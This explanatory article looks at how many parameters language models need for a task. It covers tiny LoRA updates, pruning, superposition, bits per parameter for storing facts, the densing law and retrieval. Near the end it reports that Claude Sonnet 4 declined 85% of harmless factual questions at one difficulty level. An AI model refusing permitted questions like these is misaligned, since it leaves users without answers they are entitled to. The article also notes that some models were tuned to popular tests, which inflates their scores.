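Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, which is too few to store even one bit about each of the 7,500 training problems, so the update can't be a memorised list of answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this idea by using TinyLoRA's compression to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. The 208 bits also can't contain English, arithmetic and a method for solving word problems, so all of that must already be in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues similarly theorise that the model already has the knowledge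 and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

### A small update is not a small model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide definitions that make the distinction exact. The complexity of a task, C(T), is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The conditional complexity, C(T | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can also use the weights θ of a trained model, free of charge. One could always turn the second program into a self-contained one by packing the weights in with it, so, apart from a small constant:

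C(T) ≤ C(T | θ) + size of θ

A TinyLoRA adapter shows that C(T | θ) is small, but whether a small model could do the task depends on C(T). The adapter only puts an upper limit of 15.2 gigabytes on C(T), the size of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits per parameter. Seeing the model do the task already establishes that limit. A small specialist model that does the task puts a low upper limit on C(T).

Suppose a library holds 1,024 programs. Ten bits are enough to pick one of them, however long it is, but those bits are useless without the library. The other 1,023 programs could be deleted only if the chosen program doesn't use code from them, and the number of bits needed to pick it doesn't show whether it does.

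Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes could adapt models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks. They also compared models before and after the instruction and reasoning training that usually follows pretraining. Models with pretraining alone could score well, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. The later training made the necessary programs far shorter. The size of a tiny update to an Instruct model therefore excludes most of the adaptation, which Alibaba had already done.

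*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that small updates select existing behaviour. The researchers trained randomly chosen fractions of a LoRA adapter. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed-sounding replies late in a conversation, and training 5% of the adapter brought this out about as strongly as training all of it. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. The size of the update needed measured how close a behaviour was to what the model already tended to do, rather than how much of the network the behaviour used.

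A tiny update reduces the storage needed for each specialised version of a model, but not the memory or computation needed to run it. A company could keep one copy of Qwen2.5-7B in memory and store a 26-byte adapter for each of a million customers, using 26 megabytes in total. Each answer would still need all 15.2 gigabytes of weights and about 15 billion operations per token.

### Larger models need smaller updates

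Larger models need smaller updates to learn a task, which we would not expect if their extra parameters were simply idle. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension on MRPC fell as models grew, across many model families. RoBERTa-Base needed 896 numbers, and RoBERTa-Large needed 207. Morris and colleagues found the same trend within the Qwen2.5 family, and expect that a handful of numbers may be enough to train trillion-parameter models for many tasks.

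This trend may come partly from how both groups measured it. They set the target as a share of the final score, and larger models tend to start closer to it. If a model scores 91.7% before any of its parameters change, and its best possible score is 95%, it has already passed 95% of that best score. But *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the gains themselves also differed by model size. Fine-tuning on only 29 examples of worked reasoning substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse.

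Larger models seem easier to adapt, probably because they have more existing skills to select from. This is evidence against the simplest version of the surplus argument, in which the extra parameters do nothing for the task. The broader argument could still hold, because parameters that make a solution easier to find may not be needed to carry it out. In the AdderBoard contest, networks with weights set by hand were several times smaller than any found by training. A firm that replaces a large model with a small one may therefore have a model big enough for the task, but it will probably need more examples and a larger update to adapt it.

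## Whether one skill can be learned alone or cut out of a general model

Deleting parts of a model and testing what remains is a more direct way to find out how much of the model a task needs. If a general model's mathematics and French were stored in separate parameters, anyone who needed only the mathematics could delete the French. Researchers have tried deleting single weights, neurons, layers and whole experts, and the results vary widely. The alternative is to train a network on one skill from the start, which can fail even if the network is large enough to hold the skill.

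### Scoring and removing neurons

To prune a model for a task, researchers run it on examples of the task, score each neuron by how much it matters on those examples, and delete the lowest-scoring ones. They then usually retrain the rest on the task to recover lost performance. A neuron here is one of the inner values in a layer's feed-forward part, together with the weights that compute it and pass it on. In a gated feed-forward part, deleting one neuron removes a row from two of the matrices and a column from the third, which is 3d parameters in a model of width d. The remaining matrices are smaller but otherwise ordinary, so the model takes up less memory and runs somewhat faster.

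Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, scored each neuron by comparing its activity on the task with its activity on other text:

S = (μ_task − μ_other) / (σ + ε)

Here μ_task is the neuron's average absolute activation on 800 prompts from the task, and μ_other is the same average on prompts for reading comprehension and everyday conversation. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation over all the prompts, makes neurons with large and small activations comparable, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on mathematics and 0.2 on the other prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 2.

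Siam and colleagues pruned four Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics or code. They tested the mathematics models on GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval. After pruning, they trained LoRA adapters on about 7,000 examples of the task. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after this retraining.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
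|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 / 92.6 | 82.1 / 82.2 | 79.3 / 82.3 | 45.1 / 50.6 |
| 20% | 85.7 / 88.2 | 68.9 / 74.4 | 65.9 / 78.0 | 32.9 / 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 / 73.8 | 22.4 / 51.3 | 43.3 / 68.3 | 6.7 / 31.1 |

Pruning harmed the smaller models more. With 35% of their neurons removed, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lost 39% of its original score and the 1.5-billion-parameter one lost 73%. Pruning also made the models less able to end their answers. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model fell into endless repetition in 99.7% of its answers, although 69% of them had first reached the correct result.

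These percentages overstate how much of the whole model was removed, because Siam and colleagues cut only feed-forward neurons and left the attention parts and word tables alone. Removing 35% of those neurons reduced the memory a 7-billion-parameter model used from 14.3 GB to 10.6 GB, or by 26%.

They also tried the reverse, deleting the highest-scoring neurons. Performance on the task nearly collapsed with 5% of the neurons gone and collapsed completely at around 10%, while answers to the reading and conversation prompts changed much less. Some neurons therefore matter far more for mathematics than for conversation. But the other 90% can't all be removed without harm, since deleting just the lowest-scoring 20% lowered the larger mathematics model's score by nearly nine points.

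Part of that damage comes from the scoring formula. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on the task and 0.8 on other text can get the same score as one averaging 0.1 and 0.4, even though the first is five times as active on the task. Pruning by this score tends to remove neurons that serve both the task and other text, including some that the task needs.

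### Targeted and random cuts

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) instead scored each neuron by how much the loss on the task changes when it is removed. Testing every neuron separately takes too long in a language model, so they estimated the change from the loss gradients that training normally uses. They applied this method to Llama-3.2-1B on the task of predicting Python code. Besides neurons, they removed entries from the list of numbers that passes through the layers, which makes the whole model narrower.

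After retraining on Python, the pruned models did better than both networks trained from scratch on Python and networks trained on the outputs of a larger Llama with 8 billion parameters (distillation). Pruning took much less data to reach a given loss at a given size. That count leaves out the data Meta used to train Llama-3.2-1B, so the advantage is for someone who already has a general model. Michaud and colleagues present the result as tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each size.

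They also removed parts at random. The targeted cuts did less damage at first, but the difference disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the width. The targeted version took 5,365 training steps to return to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and at that step the random version had a loss of 1.301.

Siam and colleagues found that targeted pruning beat random pruning in all four models and at every level, but they compared the two before retraining. Michaud and colleagues also found targeted cuts better at that stage, so the findings need not conflict. A good score for choosing what to cut reduces the initial damage, but enough retraining can repair the damage from a poor one. Random cuts might not catch up with as little retraining as Siam and colleagues used.

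Inaccurate scores also partly explain the result on Llama. The estimated scores for neurons agreed fairly well with the true effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.80 between their logarithms. For positions in the width, the correlation was only 0.05, so the "targeted" choice of positions was close to random.

### Why skills have no clear boundaries

If some neurons handled Python and others handled everything else, random cuts should have destroyed much that the targeted cuts preserved, and recovery from the random cuts should have taken longer. Michaud and colleagues see the result as a sign that skills are spread over many neurons. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the text that the network represents, such as the language or whether a bracket is open. When there are too few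 neurons for each feature to have its own, the network represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns share neurons.

Suppose two neurons represent three features: Python as (1, 0), French as (−0.5, 0.87) and chemistry as (−0.5, −0.87). To detect French, the next layer multiplies the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. This gives 1 for French text and −0.5 for the other two, and the layer can ignore negative values. Two neurons can represent three features this way if the features rarely occur together.

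Now suppose the owner needs only Python and French. Deleting the first neuron erases Python, and deleting the second reduces the French signal from 1 to 0.25. Either deletion does immediate damage, even though one neuron is enough for two features. With the second neuron gone, Python still produces 1 and French produces −0.5, so retraining only has to adjust the next layer to treat positive values as Python and negative values as French. A pruned model can therefore lose a skill immediately but recover it quickly with retraining.

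Michaud and colleagues saw similar entanglement in much smaller networks trained on two unrelated groups of puzzles. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping its skill at one group, but a little retraining often restored some of its skill at the other too. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random numbers a network started from. Further training on the wanted puzzles, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, made the networks easier to prune and permanently removed the unwanted skill. The same penalty made Llama easier to prune but slightly raised its loss, and pruning and retraining without it was more efficient.

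Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, measured how much performance a model loses when it is pruned without retraining. They removed neurons, in both the attention and feed-forward parts, that had little effect on a chosen language, subject area and type of task. Removing 25% of Llama 3 8B this way lowered its average scores from 46.7 to 38.9 on tests in several languages, from 59.8 to 53.2 on tests in several subject areas, and from 57.0 to 52.2 on several types of task. Methods that ignored the intended use mostly did far worse. The specialised models kept 83% to 92% of the scores they were meant to preserve, but they also kept 80% of their general ability, so the pruning didn't separate wanted from unwanted skills very well.

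Removing individual weights is more precise than removing whole neurons, but using task examples to choose which weights to remove still helps little. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. Its average score on three exam-style tests fell from 72.5 to 67.3 when they chose the weights using general text, and to 68.4 when they also used examples from the tests. With 75% of the weights removed, both versions scored about 35. These tests cover dozens of subjects, so the benefit might be larger for a narrower task.

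### Experts separate more cleanly

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into parts, called experts, that work on different tokens, and these parts are easier to remove. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) kept 128 of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each subject area, they used 25 examples to choose which experts to keep. Without retraining, the pruned model averaged 66.6 on eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. When the 128 experts were chosen at random, the average was 17.4.

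They also deleted the experts that ranked in the top half for one subject but not for the others. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 9.8 points and on science questions by 1.7, while the programming score rose by 2.0. Deleting the science experts lowered the science score by 11.8 points and the programming score by 2.3. Researchers pruning ordinary models have mostly failed to find this kind of separation.

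Keeping only a quarter of the experts had erratic effects. DeepSeek-R1's score on medical exam questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6, but the score of the closely related DeepSeek-V3-0324 fell only from 87.5 to 84.6.

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, made a coding specialist by removing half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reduced it from 36 billion parameters to 19 billion. Its score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, went from 89.0% to 89.6%, but its score on MBPP+, another set of Python problems, fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general conversation.

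Pruning experts saves memory but little computation, because the router still picks eight of the remaining experts for every token. Quantization also saves memory, by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Jha found that, for a given amount of memory, pruning was better than quantizing the full model only when quantization would have had to go below 3 bits per parameter.

Jha tried ranking experts by how much more they mattered for code than for conversation, much as Siam and colleagues had ranked neurons. The pruned models got worse as this contrast was given more weight. Experts that matter for every kind of text also matter for code, but a ranking that favours specialised experts scores them low, so pruning removes them. The best rule for Qwen did 12.8 points worse than a competing rule on Google's Gemma 4, so rules need to be tested on each model.

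Some of the removable experts may be surplus for every task. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that models matched their original performance with about half their experts removed, and that performance began to fall at a similar point across subjects. The researchers take this as a sign that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than from any particular subject. However, they used general text to choose which experts to keep, which favours experts with general uses. Jha's model got worse at conversation, which shows that a cut made for one subject also removes experts needed for other tasks.

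### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer removes only what it would have added to each token's list of numbers. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try deleting each layer on its own, measure accuracy on the task, and permanently remove the layer whose absence gives the highest accuracy. They repeat this until accuracy falls too far. On Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.0%. A version they pruned, fine-tuned and pruned again scored 87.4% with 8 of its 32 layers removed.

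Naim and colleagues report even larger gains in mathematics, but from very low starting points. Their Llama 3.1 8B scored 15% on GSM8K before any pruning or fine-tuning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.3% for the same model. Naim and colleagues chose harder problems from GSM8K, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Removing a layer may have changed how the model presented its answers more than how well it calculated.

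Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of Llama's layers, choosing them by general rules instead of by accuracy on the task. Retraining brought its average on multiple-choice tests back to about 90% of the original, but its mathematics score recovered much less. They retrained all the remaining parameters on GSM8K's training problems, using solutions written by the unpruned model. Llama's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning and recovered to 51.5% after retraining. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%, while Mistral 7B, which scored 46.1% before pruning, recovered to only 11.3%.

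The pruned models had trouble with arithmetic itself. One worked through a word problem about chickens correctly until it had to multiply 32 by 6, and wrote 364. On problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have single-digit answers, pruning cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it to 51.1%. Longer retraining may not be enough. Shrestha and colleagues tested a published Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then retrained on 94 billion tokens, and it retained only 49% of its GSM8K score. Its developers reported better results after several further stages of training.

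A model only has to prefer one option to answer a multiple-choice question, but an early miscalculation in a worked solution can make every later step wrong. The tasks may also depend on different layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing single layers from Llama 3.1 8B affected mathematics questions across more of the network than commonsense questions. Naim and colleagues likewise found that fewer layers could be removed before performance fell on reasoning tasks than on other tasks.

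### Learning a skill alone

Training a small network on only the wanted skill avoids having to separate that skill from others later. Michaud and colleagues tested this with a task about parity, which is 0 if a group of bits has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number.

Each input has 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. Each control bit has its own group of four ordinary bits, and the network has to learn which bits belong to which group. In each of the four simple subtasks, only one control bit is on, and the answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the network faces the combined task, where the answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

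Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mix of the four subtasks and the combined task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, typically in the first 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks of the same design on the combined task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though every example was of the combined task, compared with one in five for the first group.

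The combined task is hard to learn alone because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still can't do better than guessing, since the last bit decides the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the subtasks can calculate the four parities and then take the parity of those. If they are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is 1 because the number of ones is odd.

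All 80 networks had about 25,600 parameters, and 27 of them could do the combined task, so that size was sufficient. The other 40 failed to learn it because their training data was too narrow. A skill can therefore require broad training data to learn even when a small network can run it. A specialist trained only on its own task may fail because it lacks easier examples, even if it has enough parameters.

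A skill can also require a larger network to learn than to run. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues started with a general digit recogniser with 2,400 hidden neurons. They could consistently prune it to fewer than 25 while keeping 97% accuracy on handwritten even digits. Networks that small didn't consistently reach 97% when trained from scratch or by distillation. Ordinary training also didn't produce the smallest solutions in the AdderBoard contest, but here pruning a larger network did.

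Michaud and colleagues call the parity task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether effects this strong occur in real tasks. They note that developers can train many specialised systems on data from one field, and that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The subtasks in their experiment were components of the combined task. A coding model might similarly need simple exercises before difficult ones, but the experiment gives no evidence that it needs unrelated material such as French text.

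### Spare parameters and other skills

The case for small specialists assumes that a generalist uses some of its parameters for skills the task doesn't need. The mixture-of-experts results support this, because deleting one subject's experts mostly hurts that subject. Being able to remove parameters from an ordinary model is weaker evidence, because those parameters may not have held any other skill. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a single task, working out a linear function from examples. Several of its layers were still redundant, and some made it less accurate. Those layers can't have held other skills, because the network had never learned any. Some of the removable parameters in a generalist are probably also left over from training.

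The case also assumes that unused skills can be absent without harming performance on the task. This depends on whether they are left out of training or removed afterwards. In the parity experiment, the model could not learn the combined task in the time allowed when the simpler subtasks were left out of training. Removing skills from a trained model is often less harmful, particularly if the model is then retrained. But the harm to arithmetic was large, and some of the supposedly unused skills may share parameters with the task or serve as steps within it. A developer can therefore train a model broadly and specialise it afterwards, as long as this doesn't remove parts that the task also uses.

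Poor performance after pruning doesn't prove that the task needed the removed parameters. Siam and colleagues removed 35% of the neurons from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and retrained it. The pruned model solved 73.8% of the GSM8K problems using 10.6 GB of memory, while an unpruned 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 84.0% using 2.9 GB. On code, the pruned larger model scored higher than the smaller one, 68.3% against 62.8%, but needed more than three times the memory. At least for school mathematics, the task needs far fewer parameters than pruning the larger model would suggest.

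## How many parameters facts and skills need

School mathematics fits into a small model partly because a model can calculate answers it has never seen. But a model has to store a fact such as the year a football club played its first match to give it reliably, because the year can't be calculated. The facts a task requires therefore set a lower limit on the model's size, which is easier to work out than any limit set by skills.

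### Facts, procedures and bits

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many alternatives it rules out. Picking one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year between 1500 and 2025, which takes about 9 bits. Knowing when similar institutions began may narrow the range and save a bit or two, but the model has to store the remaining bits.

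A skill is a procedure, and its length doesn't grow with the number of problems it can solve. A table of sums for all 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would take about 3 × 10²¹ bits, but the smallest trained network in the AdderBoard contest adds such numbers with 62 parameters. By contrast, each random ten-digit telephone number takes 33 bits to store, so storing twice as many takes twice the space.

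Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the groups for procedures and language, but the group for facts must be large enough to hold the information in them. This division is useful, but real networks don't separate their parameters so neatly. Pruning experiments suggest that different skills share neurons, and facts may share them too. Many tasks also need both facts and procedures. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers still has to store the fact that 7 times 8 is 56.

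### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people to measure how much a network can store. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program picked each detail at random from a fixed list, such as 200 cities or 300 universities, except for the place of work, which depended only on the employer and so added no information. Together with a pronoun, these details come to 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, recording which names are in use takes about 4 more bits per person.

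Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into English sentences and trained networks on them from scratch, using a slightly modernised version of the GPT-2 design with 1 million to 500 million parameters. They measured the loss on only the words that carried the details. The number of bits a network has stored about a fact is the bits in the fact minus the network's remaining uncertainty about it. If a network gives the right birth city a probability of 1, it has stored all 7.6 bits. At a probability of one half it has stored 6.6 bits, and at 1 in 200 it has stored none.

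As the number of people grew, the amount stored levelled off at 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, regardless of the network's depth or width. Networks learned almost everything when the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can store 6 billion bits, or 120 million facts if each fact takes 50 bits. Fifty bits is a generous estimate because it covers a whole invented biography, although a real fact about something with a long and unusual name may need more.

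The networks needed to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in different words, to store 2 bits per parameter. With only 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through a large collection of web pages may include the capital of the United States a million times and the opening date of a small museum twice, so a real model learns some facts far more thoroughly than others.

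Junk text reduced capacity further. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the amount of useful knowledge networks stored fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Starting each useful passage with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the factor of 20 to 2.

The design of the network mattered less. At 1,000 exposures, removing the feed-forward part of every layer left the capacity per parameter unchanged. Attention can evidently store facts too, though many researchers regard the feed-forward parts as where a transformer stores them. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward parts reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

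A network can also store a fact without being able to use it. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li showed that networks trained on only one wording of each biography could repeat it but answer almost no questions about it. Training on varied wordings solved this. The figure of 2 bits refers to knowledge that a network can use to answer questions after some fine-tuning.

A later estimate is higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional precision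 did not increase how much the networks stored.

The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits probably reflects what each experiment counted and how long it ran. Morris and colleagues counted any string that a network could reproduce, whereas the networks trained on biographies had to connect each fact with many possible sentences. The random strings were also repeated far more often than the biographies. A network with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 strings, and it was trained on 2 billion in total, including repeats. If the dataset contained 36,000 strings, each would have appeared more than 50,000 times.

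The table applies these results to a 3-billion-parameter model, again at 50 bits per fact. The first row comes from an experiment on quantization.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, then reduced to 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 42 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 60 million |
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 120 million |
| Random strings, very long training | 3.6 | 216 million |

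These figures are for how much a model can store, and one trained on ordinary text may store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Li cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Wikidata, a database, covers many more things than Wikipedia has articles about, so most of the facts it would add are obscure.

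Large language models can't store all their training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Morris and colleagues also trained small networks on real text, and the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more data than they could memorise, they retained less about each passage and got better at predicting new text, possibly because a full network can only improve by storing what many passages have in common. If so, limited capacity may help a small model learn general patterns.

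### Capability density

Small models have improved quickly on standard tests even though the cost of storing a fact seems fixed. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, express this improvement as capability density:

ρ = N̂ / N

A model's density is N̂/N, where N is the model's size and N̂ is the size that a reference model would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

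The reference is a curve rather than a single model. Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. From these they fitted a formula for the loss on the tests' correct answers:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

As before, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Models this small do little better than guessing on the tests, so their scores can't show how loss relates to performance. The researchers instead used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. To find N̂ for a new model, they run both steps backwards, converting its score to a loss and then that loss to the size the reference would need if trained on a trillion tokens.

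They did this for 29 open models and five tests of exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By 2024 the best models had reached about 3. A straight line fitted the logarithm of the record density well:

ln ρ_max = At + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, so the record doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The paper's summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

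Longer training accounts for part of the trend. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference model is always trained on one trillion. A model's density therefore rises when its developer trains it longer, even if nothing else in the method changes. Users still get a smaller model for the same score, but longer training alone can't keep the trend going at this rate.

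Some of the scores are also too high. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tuned some models to popular tests and that test questions may have leaked into training data. Inflated scores are especially likely to distort the law because it is based only on the models that set records, and a model with an inflated score is more likely to set one.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, also object that the reference models are tiny and made by the researchers' own group, and that the analysis ignores some obvious confounding factors. They accuse the researchers of using statistical tricks to make the fit look more significant, but don't say which ones.

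Compressing a model does not always make it denser. Xiao and colleagues compared pruned or distilled models with their originals, and only Google's Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. They suspect that the others had too little training after compression.

### A test of obscure facts

Li, who works at the startup Pine AI, argues that the densing law mixes skills with facts, and that only skills can fit in fewer parameters as methods improve. To test factual knowledge separately, he assembled 1,400 questions, many about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on.

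The questions come in seven levels of 200 each, defined by what models of increasing size can answer. For example, a question belongs to the third level if Qwen3 32B gets it right and Qwen2.5 7B doesn't. Li later dropped 89 faulty questions. A model's score is its average accuracy across the levels.

He fitted these scores to the sizes of 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

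Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score on these questions at a fixed model size rose by 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to these questions, the score would have risen by 0.0129 a month, enough for a model to match one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier.

Li estimates that a year of progress improved factual recall about as much as making a model 27% larger. The densing law implies that a year of progress is equivalent to having almost 11 times as many parameters. Even at the top of Li's 95% range, 0.0033 a month, a year of progress is equivalent to less than a doubling of parameters.

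Published scores on other tests show a similar contrast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, they gained 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had published scores. Some of the GPQA gain comes from extra computation rather than from fitting skills into less space, because newer models often write long reasoning before they answer.

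Extra computation does little to help models recall obscure facts. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning added 2.3 points on average, mostly at the middle difficulty levels, and didn't help at the hardest level. Apparently, reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones. The same should apply to looped models, which run text through the same layers several times and so add computation without adding storage.

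Mixture-of-experts models provide another check because their total and active parameter counts differ widely. Among 41 of them, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC think part of this gap is an artefact because most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. They note that the typical errors in the first version of Li's paper were closer together, at a factor of 1.49 for predicting total size from scores and 1.69 for predicting active size. The experiments with invented biographies give more direct evidence that total parameters matter more for storing facts. A network with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary network's.

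Whether a model gets a fact right depends on how often the fact appears in text, as well as on how famous its subject is. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Nearly every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few mention the year it opened. A small model can therefore seem reliable on a subject and still get the details wrong.

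Li's work has serious limitations. Li, the only author, says he used his own AI agent and Claude Code to generate the first version's paper, code and data in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code didn't score wrong answers the way the paper described, and that over 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate of GPT-5.5's size dropped from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The revised paper uses a simpler scoring rule and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This uncertainty of about threefold in each direction means the method can't determine a closed model's size with any precision.

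The finding that recall hasn't improved at a fixed size is more secure, because it held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran, including using separate baselines for each developer and removing models that use extended reasoning. However, the test can't distinguish between a model that doesn't know an answer and one that declines to give it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, and the newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower. If newer open models also decline more often, they may store more facts than their scores suggest.

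The flat trend describes what developers have done so far, which may fall short of what is possible. It doesn't show that any of these models had reached 2 bits per parameter. Developers may have given obscure facts a low priority, as Microsoft seems to have done with phi-4, which is strong in mathematics but weak at factual recall. Someone who needed a small model to remember particular facts could still train it on them repeatedly.

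### Keeping facts outside the model

Repeated training is often impractical even when a model has plenty of parameters to store the facts. For example, if a shop sells 100,000 products, each with 20 details of 10 bits, its catalogue contains 20 million bits and would fit in 10 million parameters. But showing the model each of the 2 million details 1,000 times, in sentences of ten tokens, would take 20 billion training tokens, about 40% of what phi-1 used in its initial training. The shop would also have to retrain the model whenever prices changed.

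The usual alternative to storing facts in parameters is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. A correction to a document takes effect immediately, and the collection can grow without a larger model. Li cites earlier research in which retrieval worked for less popular facts that models couldn't reliably recall. Retrieval is the strongest reply to the argument that small models can't know enough, because the facts a task depends on don't necessarily have to be in the parameters.

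Retrieval adds computation because the model has to process the retrieved passages. For a 3-billion-parameter model, processing 500 extra tokens takes about 3 trillion operations, about as many as a 30-billion-parameter model needs to write a 50-token answer from memory. The small model would still respond faster on most hardware, because a chip can process prompt tokens together but has to generate an answer one token at a time.

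The model also needs some knowledge to search. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant about acetaminophen, and the database lists the drug under its British name, paracetamol. A keyword search for "acetaminophen" finds nothing, so the model has to recognize that both names refer to the same drug and search for "paracetamol". The pharmacy can add a list of synonyms, but the list will cover only the cases somebody anticipated. A model that reviews contracts has a similar problem, because it will look up a rule only if it recognizes that one may apply.

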